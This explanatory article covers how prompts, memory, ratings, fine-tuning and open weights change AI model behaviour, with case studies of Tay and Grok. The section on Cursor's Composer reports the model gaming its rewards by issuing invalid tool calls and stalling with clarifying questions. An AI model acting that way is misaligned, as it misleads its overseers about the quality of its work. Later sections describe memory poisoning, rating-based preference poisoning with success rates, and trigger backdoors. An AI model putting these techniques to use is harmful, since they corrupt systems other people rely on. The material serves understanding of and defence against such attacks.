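# How users can change the behaviour of trainable AI systems, and whether they can make them harmful

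## What does it mean to change a trained AI system's behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text and then writes text, one word or piece of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers train them to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Other people can also change how these systems behave. Users instruct them and rate their answers, businesses retrain them for their own purposes, and some models are free for anyone to download and alter. Most of these changes are harmless, and many are ones the product is designed to allow, but some are harmful. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse within a day of its launch, and researchers have since removed the safeguards from far more capable models.

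People say "I taught the chatbot to do that" about several different kinds of change. Telling a chatbot to be rude changes one conversation, while retraining a downloaded copy changes the program itself. Knowing where a chatbot's behaviour comes from helps to tell these apart.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting those strengths when the model makes mistakes. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had 175 billion weights. The combined effect of a model's weights makes it likely to refuse to give bomb-making advice, and the file contains no line forbidding such advice that someone could delete.

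In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has learned grammar, chemistry, slurs and poetry, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions.

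Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 people wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model on them. The same group then ranked the model's own answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings and scored new answers, and further training adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is a form of preference tuning. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse requests, by showing it examples of declining or rewarding it for declining.

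For the largest models in that project, the two post-training steps took about 65 units of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pre-training. Yet people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 without post-training, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers now rely more on post-training, but models still gain broad knowledge first and learn how to respond afterwards.

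Anyone who has a trained model's weights, or is given access by someone who does, can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory this takes by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on whose effect is added to theirs. Türkoğlu describes a compressed variant that researchers used to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes of memory, about as much as one professional graphics card has.

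The maker builds a product around the model, which adds two more layers. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Much of it is routine. For example, Lawfare quotes a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and headers when a person asks it to. Businesses that build on someone else's model also write standing instructions; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls these businesses operators. The other layer is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or responses and blocks some of them. A refusal can therefore come from the weights, the system prompt or a classifier, and the user may not be able to tell which.

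### One harmless request, by every route

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to always answer in rhyme. The obvious way is to type "always answer in rhyme". The model processes this instruction along with the rest of the conversation and answers in rhyme, without any change to its weights.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lets users make this sort of change freely. In its example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate also lifts the default against swearing. But if the chatbot belongs to a bank that has instructed it to use plain prose, that instruction overrides a customer's request for rhyme. In a very long chat, the software drops some of the older material, so the model may no longer see the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates defaults such as tone, which users can steer, from hard rules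 that no prompt is supposed to change, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the hard rules.

If the bank itself had wanted rhyming replies, it could have put the same sentence in its system prompt. Every customer would then have received them until someone at the bank edited the prompt.

A user who is tired of repeating the request can ask ChatGPT to remember it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares one part of the memory feature to custom instructions, because the product may add stored information to new conversations. Memory is thus a prompt that the software enters again for the user. The rhymes now persist from one chat to the next for that account. They can be hard to get rid of because, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

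Memories can also come from someone other than the account holder. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that an attacker could plant outside content that caused assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store a false memory about their user. The assistant could use that memory long after the original content was gone. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested planted memories in systems that already held about 50 ordinary sessions. The planted memories still worked, but less often, because they had to compete with genuine memories for retrieval.

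Suppose the user clicks the thumbs-up under every rhyming answer. The clicks don't change the current model, but they give the company data that it may use to train a later one. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that conversations on personal accounts may be used for training unless the user opts out, and that even then, rating an answer may make the entire conversation available for training. Business accounts are opted out by default. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates an answer. If enough people upvoted rhyming answers and the company trained on their ratings, the next model might rhyme a little more often for everyone. A single user has no way of checking whether their ratings had any effect.

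A business can go further and pay for fine-tuning. It uploads questions with rhyming answers, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and that copy then rhymes without being told to. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024) points out that the customer changes the weights without ever having direct access to them. The brief named six large companies that offered such a service or planned to. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers cannot start new jobs either. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027.

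Everything so far concerns hosted models, which stay on computers that a provider controls. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes it as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. The enthusiast can therefore download one, fine-tune it on verse with LoRA and put the result online. The original stays the same for the people who use it, but anyone who downloads the new copy gets a model that answers in rhyme, and no company can take that copy back.

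*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month. Users can also trivially switch off any filters that come with an open-weight model.

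| Route | Who has access | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt | Anyone who can use the chatbot | The text the model reads | That conversation, at most | That user |
| An operator's system prompt | A business building on the model | The text the model reads | Until the operator edits it | Everyone using that operator's product |
| Stored memory | The account holder, and sometimes whoever wrote content the assistant reads | Notes that the product adds to later conversations | Until someone deletes the notes or the product revises them | One account |
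| Ratings and usage data | Users whose data the provider collects, though the provider chooses what to train on | The weights of a later model | As long as that model stays in service, possibly longer if its successors train on the same data | Everyone using that model |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Customers the provider admits | The weights of a private copy | Until the provider retires the base model | The customer and the customer's own users |
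| Altering downloaded weights | Anyone with the file and enough computing power | The weights of a copy | Indefinitely | Whoever runs that copy |

Security researchers sometimes use different categories. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) together, because in all of them someone uses data to make a model misbehave. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it hides the difference that matters most to everyone else. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and so has to work again in each new conversation, while harmful fine-tuning and data poisoning leave behind a changed model.

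Sources also disagree somewhat about how much difference open weights make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, calls the removal of safety training far cheaper when the weights are public. Stanford HAI had found it just as easy and affordable through a provider. But a provider can stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, and can withdraw a tuned model. Neither is possible once the weights are on other people's computers, which seems a stronger reason than cost for treating the two routes differently.

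### Three meanings of "harmful"

The mechanics are the same whether users send a system harmless rhymes, abuse or a recipe for poison. But with abuse or poison, "harmful" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A model may say offensive things, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. The words themselves harm the people they insult and the company whose name is on the product, and a reader can judge the output by reading it.

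A model may instead help someone do damage, for example by writing malware or explaining how to make a toxin. This kind of harm requires a person who plans to cause it, and the model's help has to be correct. OpenAI lists it under "harmful instructions" and admits that these cases are hard, because giving users what they ask for conflicts directly with preventing harm.

A model may also act against people without being asked to, and the victim may be the user. The danger is greatest with an agent, a system that can send email or change files by itself, though bad advice to someone who trusts the model could also do harm. OpenAI's nearest category is "misaligned goals", which includes the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. OpenAI puts ordinary mistakes, such as giving a wrong dose of medicine, in a separate category. These can also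 hurt people, but they can happen without anyone tampering with the model.

In practice, a model's politeness and its usefulness to someone who wants to cause harm can vary separately. A model that curses at its users may give no useful help to someone planning a poisoning, and a polite model may give that person sound advice.

### Why a lost refusal is not yet a harm

Researchers often test the effect of a change by sending the model a list of harmful requests before and after it and counting how many the model refuses each time. A drop in refusals is a real failure, since the maker trained the model to refuse, but several other things still have to happen before anyone gets hurt.

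A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can only help with them if it knows the answers. Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuned models complied with kinds of request that had never appeared in the fine-tuning examples. The researchers inferred that the extra training had removed guardrails and exposed existing behaviour rather than adding new bad behaviour. If that is right, such a model is about as dangerous as its earlier training made it. A weak model might agree to design a pathogen but write nonsense that helps nobody. However, Casper and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also add harmful capabilities.

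To cause harm, the answer also has to reach someone who will misuse it. On a hosted service, a safety classifier may block it even after the model has complied. If it gets through, the user may be a novelist or someone who is bored, with no intent to cause harm. Someone who does intend harm still needs materials and practical skill, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to determine how much material barriers still hold back people trying to make biological and chemical weapons.

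The same report also discusses "marginal risk", the extra risk that releasing a model creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model adds very little risk by giving instructions that anyone could find with a search engine in a minute. A weakness of the idea, which the report acknowledges, is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a lot.

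Refusals matter more as models improve. In 2025 several developers put additional safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. A refusal from such a model may be one of the few obstacles left, so losing it is more serious than losing the same refusal from a model that knows little. Researchers have to measure separately how serious the loss is, because counting refusals does not show this. OpenAI tried to do so when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for misuse, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

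## Did users teach Tay and Grok to post hate?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of users corrupting an AI system, but the public evidence that it learned anything from its users is thin. Much of that evidence is one strange sentence about the comedian Ricky Gervais. People certainly sent Tay racist messages on Twitter, and Tay certainly posted hateful ones. In the usual account, Tay learned from the messages it received and was posting racist messages of its own within a day. Researchers still repeat this account. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) describes pranksters who "train" Tay in under 24 hours, and *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes users' insults as training data.

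In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the same platform, by then renamed X. xAI traced the fault to a few lines of instructions.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) put the first tweet at 1:14 pm, apparently Lagos time, which would be 8:14 am in New York.

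Microsoft promised less about Tay's learning than people tend to remember. Tay's website, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), said that Tay got smarter the more visitors chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". On launch day, Vanian's *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. That sounds more like a memory for each user than a system in which one person's messages change the replies everyone gets. According to the blogger Neville Hobson, Microsoft named public data, which its staff had anonymised and filtered, as the primary source of Tay's language. Improvisational comedians also wrote some of the material.

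By 11:00 that morning there was a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. Russell Thomas later reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that the board's members baited Tay more or less at random for hours, which amused them but did not poison it. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user happened to discover that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone put instructions on 4chan. Thomas doesn't give a time zone, but Tay stayed online for a little over seven more hours if these are Eastern times, or a little over four if they are Pacific times.

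Just after midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) puts its total at more than 96,000 tweets, while Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016) puts it at about 93,000. Both figures average roughly 100 tweets a minute over the 16 hours Tay was posting.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", in a statement quoted in Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). It then blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", as DW's *A racist machine* (2016) reported. On 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that a subset of people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that the company had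 made a critical oversight "for this specific attack". The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out at the time that Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. His description fits the repeat command, but it would also fit a bot that reused its users' phrases.

### What Tay copied and what it composed

Many of Tay's nastiest posts were copies of text that users had told it to repeat. The Verge often found this when it searched Tay's timeline. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) suggests that Tay copied a post calling for genocide in the same way, and Neff and Nagy describe a user who got Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan. These posts are not evidence of learning, because a program can repeat a sentence without retaining it afterwards.

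Tay composed other offensive posts itself, in reply to people trying to provoke them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Users also exploited a feature that commented on photos to get Tay to caption a picture of a Nazi leader with "swag alert". The Verge found that Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer, but also posted "i love feminism now". Tay praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero and elsewhere denied that she was a real woman, without being asked to repeat either statement.

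A program could contradict itself like this without learning anything from the day's trolls. Neff and Nagy explain that Microsoft built Tay on the technology of XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. XiaoIce stores examples of conversations, searches for ones that resemble the current exchange and uses them to rank possible replies. If the stored examples include both praise and abuse of feminism, small differences in a question can bring up one or the other. Public data from the internet would supply plenty of both, but so would a day of messages from Twitter users, so the contradictions can't show whether Tay learned from the trolls.

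Tay seems to have written some hateful posts without anyone trying to provoke them. The main example came when a user who had been having an unremarkable chat with Tay asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Tay was still replying to a question, so the post was unprompted only in the sense that the user hadn't brought up Hitler. The context of some other notorious posts is unclear, including one that combined a conspiracy theory about 9/11 with praise for Hitler.

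IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) uses the Gervais reply as its example of how Tay "internalized" what trolls had taught it. Writing on Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas treated the same reply as an ordinary blunder of computer-generated text. He thought the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, as it might from a large body of text, and had attached them to the wrong person. His explanation seems more likely, because people were bringing Hitler into online arguments about atheism long before Tay existed, so the program could easily have had the association at launch.

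No one can say what share of the 96,000 posts belongs to each kind, because Microsoft deleted many of the worst ones and the surviving reports give examples but no counts.

### Did Tay learn anything?

Good evidence that Tay learned from users would be a phrase that they had planted and that Tay later used with someone who hadn't asked for it. Thomas originally wrote that text planted with the repeat command entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations. He withdrew the claim on Exploring Possibility Space after he searched for examples and found only that Tay repeated text immediately after the command and that trolls then shared screenshots. If a screenshot leaves out the command, the dictated sentence looks like Tay's own.

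An anonymous commenter under his post, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research, called it a search engine that had nothing to do with AI. The commenter thought blaming Tay made no more sense than blaming Google for an offensive search result. Although the claim comes from an anonymous source, it fits Neff and Nagy's description of a program that looks up old conversations.

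People who believe that Tay learned have mostly inferred it from Microsoft's statements about it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quotes a developer who told BuzzFeed on launch day that talking to Tay made it better at speaking "to you" in an appropriate and relevant way. Walker concludes that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people, but the developer was only describing how Tay would speak to the person talking to it.

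Security catalogues have since stated the inference as fact. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix states that the attack poisoned Tay's training data, but its only source is Lee's apology, in which Lee doesn't make that claim. The version in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used database of attacks on AI, goes further. According to the copy on PromptRiskDB, trolls used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, after which Tay repeated hateful language unprompted to innocent users. Thomas had earlier made essentially the same claim, then withdrawn it for lack of evidence.

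A much better documented case dates from 2014, two years before Tay, when Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not?, a game that paired each player with an unknown partner and asked them to guess whether it was a person or a program. The program reused phrases from its earlier conversations. According to a Washington Post feature republished by NDTV, after the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan said "Hi!" to his bot and it answered with a racial slur. He read the comments on the game and found that players had worked out how the bot got its phrases, and that "a handful of people" had spammed it with racist messages. He removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mildly mocked anyone who tried to put them back.

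Garvan could explain why the bot used a slur to someone who had only said hello. People had abused the bot, and it had stored their phrases and repeated them. Thomas quotes a similar report from a developer on the forum Hacker News, whose chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The developer used the logs to trace the remarks to one particularly vitriolic person. Months later the bot still occasionally made such remarks, though less often.

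So users can teach a chatbot to post hate if its maker built it to reuse what they type. Microsoft could probably have used its logs to show whether Tay worked this way. Lee did not say in his apology whether Tay ever used one user's messages in its replies to another. Microsoft also did not reveal which AI techniques Tay used, as Vanian noted, or what its "public data" contained, as New America complained three years later.

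### Abuse or negligence?

Lee describes Tay as the victim of an attack, and there is some truth in this. People shared the repeat command on 4chan and used it to publish things they knew Microsoft would hate. Walker doubts that this was "coordinated", because people don't need a plan to type rude things at a chatbot. Lee took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing that this could happen.

The critics thought the abuse of Tay should have been easy to foresee. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, said that a bot people can teach to be racist is badly designed. Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had called a whore, argued that designers have failed if they don't ask how their product could hurt someone. Ingram reports that the AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested some simple precautions: a list of forbidden words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first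 few days, even if that slowed Tay down.

Besides Garvan's bot, another public precedent was a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures. Staff at the website Gawker built a bot that got Coca-Cola's account to publish passages from *Mein Kampf*.

Microsoft had taken some precautions. Lee described extensive filtering and user studies in the Microsoft post. Tay had prepared replies about the killing of Eric Garner by police and about Gamergate, the online harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn. XiaoIce, by Lee's figures, was chatting with some 40 million people in China without a comparable scandal. But Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which was already notorious for harassment, so XiaoIce's success was a poor guide to what would happen to Tay.

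Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) gives a more general reason to blame designers less. Rules of politeness vary so much between situations and cultures that nobody can program them all in advance, and a system prevented from learning bad things may also miss good ones. This is a reasonable defence of a chatbot that learns, but it does little to excuse a command that let any stranger dictate posts to Microsoft's account. The trolls are to blame for what they typed, but Microsoft chose to publish it on Twitter without anyone checking it first, so negligence is the stronger charge.

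### Grok's sixteen hours

People on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. According to xAI (2025), at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the model added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was meant to follow. The company noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. In that time Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that it also made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

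xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether a problem goes away. It blamed three instructions given to Grok. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending politically correct people. The second was to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI explained that together these led Grok to prioritise fitting in with the earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly or refusing, so when a thread contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it.

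Users therefore supplied the text that Grok imitated. Some did so on purpose. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage", and that Musk complained Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The posts were part of Grok's prompt, so they could affect its replies without any change to its weights. xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other service running on a Grok model was affected. This is the company's account of its own failure, but if the other services were unaffected, that is strong evidence for its explanation, since the models behaved normally wherever the extra lines were absent.

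That account looks incomplete, because xAI had made a deliberate change a few days before the accidental one. Over the 4 July weekend, by Czopek's dating, it updated Grok's published instructions to say that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI connected Grok's rightward turn with the new wording. xAI did not include this line among the three it blamed. Yet The Decoder reported that xAI removed the line from Grok 3's instructions after the antisemitic posts, while leaving a similar one in the instructions for Grok 4, its newer model. xAI made both changes itself, and the deliberate one may have contributed to the posts. xAI's statement contains no test results that would rule this out.

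Later testing by the New York Times supports the idea that such edits matter. The newspaper compared Grok's answers to political questions under different versions of its instructions. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had by 11 July moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A short instruction can therefore shift many answers at once, though evidently not all of them.

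### Undoing the damage

xAI's repair was simple. It deleted the extra instructions, simulated the threads that had set Grok off, and checked that the replies were now acceptable. Garvan had needed to clean out his bot's stored phrases, because there the users' words had become part of what it drew on.

Microsoft never deliberately brought Tay back. It released the bot again by accident on 30 March 2016 while testing it, and Tay posted some drug-related tweets before going offline again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Vanian's article from the afternoon of the original launch already shows Tay joking about liking marijuana, so the later tweets are not good evidence that trolls had changed the bot. Some months later Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which refused to discuss politics or religion and left the conversation if a user insisted, according to IEEE Spectrum.

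Microsoft could presumably have removed the repeat command about as quickly as xAI deleted its three lines. Instead it gave up on Tay altogether, which suggests that it had found other problems or no longer thought the name was worth saving.

By mid-July, after the lines were deleted, Grok 4 was answering "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. xAI said that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the posts of 8 July (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company added an instruction that Grok's responses must come from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

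## Can ordinary users retrain a model by using it?

Ordinary users already help to retrain some models, mostly without trying to, because companies train on their reactions. Nobody has shown that Tay learned from its users, but the makers of some newer systems have published how theirs learn from users. Steering such a system on purpose is much harder than contributing to its training, because a user can normally rate only what the model has already written, and the company decides which ratings to use.

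### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which uses a model called Composer to write and change programs for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on customers' behaviour. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score, or reward.

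Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from customers' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the customers' responses into rewards, partly by looking at the edits the model made, and calculates how to adjust all of the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, customers get the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so someone who works a long day may use more than one version of Composer. Cursor keeps the cycle short because feedback is most useful for training the version that people were responding to. Training on older feedback is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

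The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of customers. After the training, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the customers' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from real customers, and developers find customers much harder to simulate than the computers those customers use.

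Composer also learned to game its rewards. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a "tool call" in the correct format. Cursor at first threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask the customer clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that contained edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

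Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. This argument is convincing for a broken tool call, which leaves the customer with nothing, but less so for bad behaviour that users enjoy.

No single customer can do much to change Composer, because the signal is noisy and Cursor needs large batches of data to see any progress. One person has far more influence when a model has few users. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that trains a personal agent on the replies it gets. A separate judge model uses each reply to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system calculates how likely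 the agent would have been to write each word if it had seen the hint first, and trains it towards those probabilities. Unlike a thumbs-down, a correction can therefore teach the agent what to do differently.

In a test of the system, a language model played a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The agent, which had 4 billion weights, passed once its first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions, before the user had mentioned any preference. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when all three users shared one model. With a separate model for each user, it took 15.0 sessions, about as long as the 15.1 needed by each of two systems that stored notes and left the weights unchanged. Sharing a model was quicker, but it meant that one user's corrections changed weights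 that the others depended on. Real people would probably take longer to train an agent because their preferences are less consistent than those of simulated users.

### How a rating changes the weights

Chatbot companies mostly collect simpler feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. One widely used method of preference tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from such choices. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied how a hostile user could exploit this kind of training, and their notation is convenient. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the method defines a reward:

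$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave that response before tuning, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability now. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, if tuning doubles the probability, about −0.69 if tuning halves it, and zero if nothing changes. This reward is "implicit" because DPO calculates it from these probabilities and doesn't need a second model to score answers, as OpenAI's method for InstructGPT did.

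When a user prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, training tries to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and converts zero to 0.5. The developer sets $\beta$; a larger value lets the model reach a low loss with smaller changes to its probabilities. Before tuning, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose tuning raises the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 20% and lowers that of the rejected response from 10% to 5%. If $\beta$ is 1, the gap between the rewards is then 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

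A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses the same log ratio but needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, which is closer to the feedback buttons in most chatbots. It makes that response more or less likely, relative to how far the model has drifted overall.

With either method, the model writes $y$ and the user only judges it, which severely limits what a user can teach. If the model makes a false statement with a probability of 0.001, someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and collecting 200 examples to upvote would take about 200,000 prompts. Upvoting a response the model nearly always gives also achieves little. Raising its probability from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. A hostile user therefore needs a response that appears often enough to upvote but can still become more common. At a probability of one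 half, collecting 200 examples takes only about 400 prompts.

### What one hostile rater could change

Hillel and colleagues used prompts that had the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false or unsafe one, and got the unwanted answer close to half the time. The rate was 43% for GPT-5, and 47% and 68% for Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, two open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. The researchers tuned only the two small models, and their main results are for Zephyr.

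The researchers simulated the records that a hostile user would leave, with high ratings for bad answers and low ratings for ordinary ones, rather than recruiting a real attacker or altering a real chatbot's feedback. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The simulated attacker aimed to make the model treat an invented animal as real, to plant false financial news and to make the model write insecure code.

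The researchers first measured the effect of preference tuning when someone could write examples directly into the training data, instead of having to prompt the model to produce them. The tuned model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. These figures are an upper limit for ordinary users, who don't have direct access to the training data, and a user with only prompts and ratings achieved much less.

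| Attacker's access | Tuning method | What the attacker planted | Bad option chosen, of two | Bad answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | KTO | False claims | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and ratings | KTO | An invented animal | 51% to 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Prompts and ratings | KTO | False financial news | 80.7% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
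| Prompts and ratings | KTO | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Prompts and ratings | DPO | An invented animal | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. With two options, 51% is about chance, so the ratings had removed the model's preference for the right answer without giving it much of a preference for the wrong one. The attack worked better with the financial news, though the model had already chosen the false version 34% of the time before it.

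On open questions, which are closer to normal use, the model rarely repeated the two planted facts. In every run with up to 5,000 examples, it went back to what it had known before, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of a company's ratings.

Insecure code is the more worrying result. After only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained the planted flaw, which turns off a check that a program is connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that tuning can more easily make a model favour something it already does than overturn what it knows. The log ratio is consistent with this, since code with this flaw is common enough in ordinary programming for a model to have learned it. Scores on a short test of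 general knowledge barely changed after any of these attacks, so a company that watched only such scores would miss the damage.

The researchers call DPO's effect comparable to KTO's, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51%. Their wording leaves unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase from the model's starting rate, but the gap is large either way. This suggests that the choice of tuning method matters a good deal.

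### One bad rating in 5,000

One person could make 200 ratings in a few days, but they would be a tenth of the data only on a very small service. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 500 of them rated a single answer each week, 200 bad ratings would be 0.02% of that week's total of a million. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, but the poisoned examples were about 1% of the data, which is 50 times higher than 0.02%.

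There is good evidence that the success of a poisoning attack may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, aiming to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears. One hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

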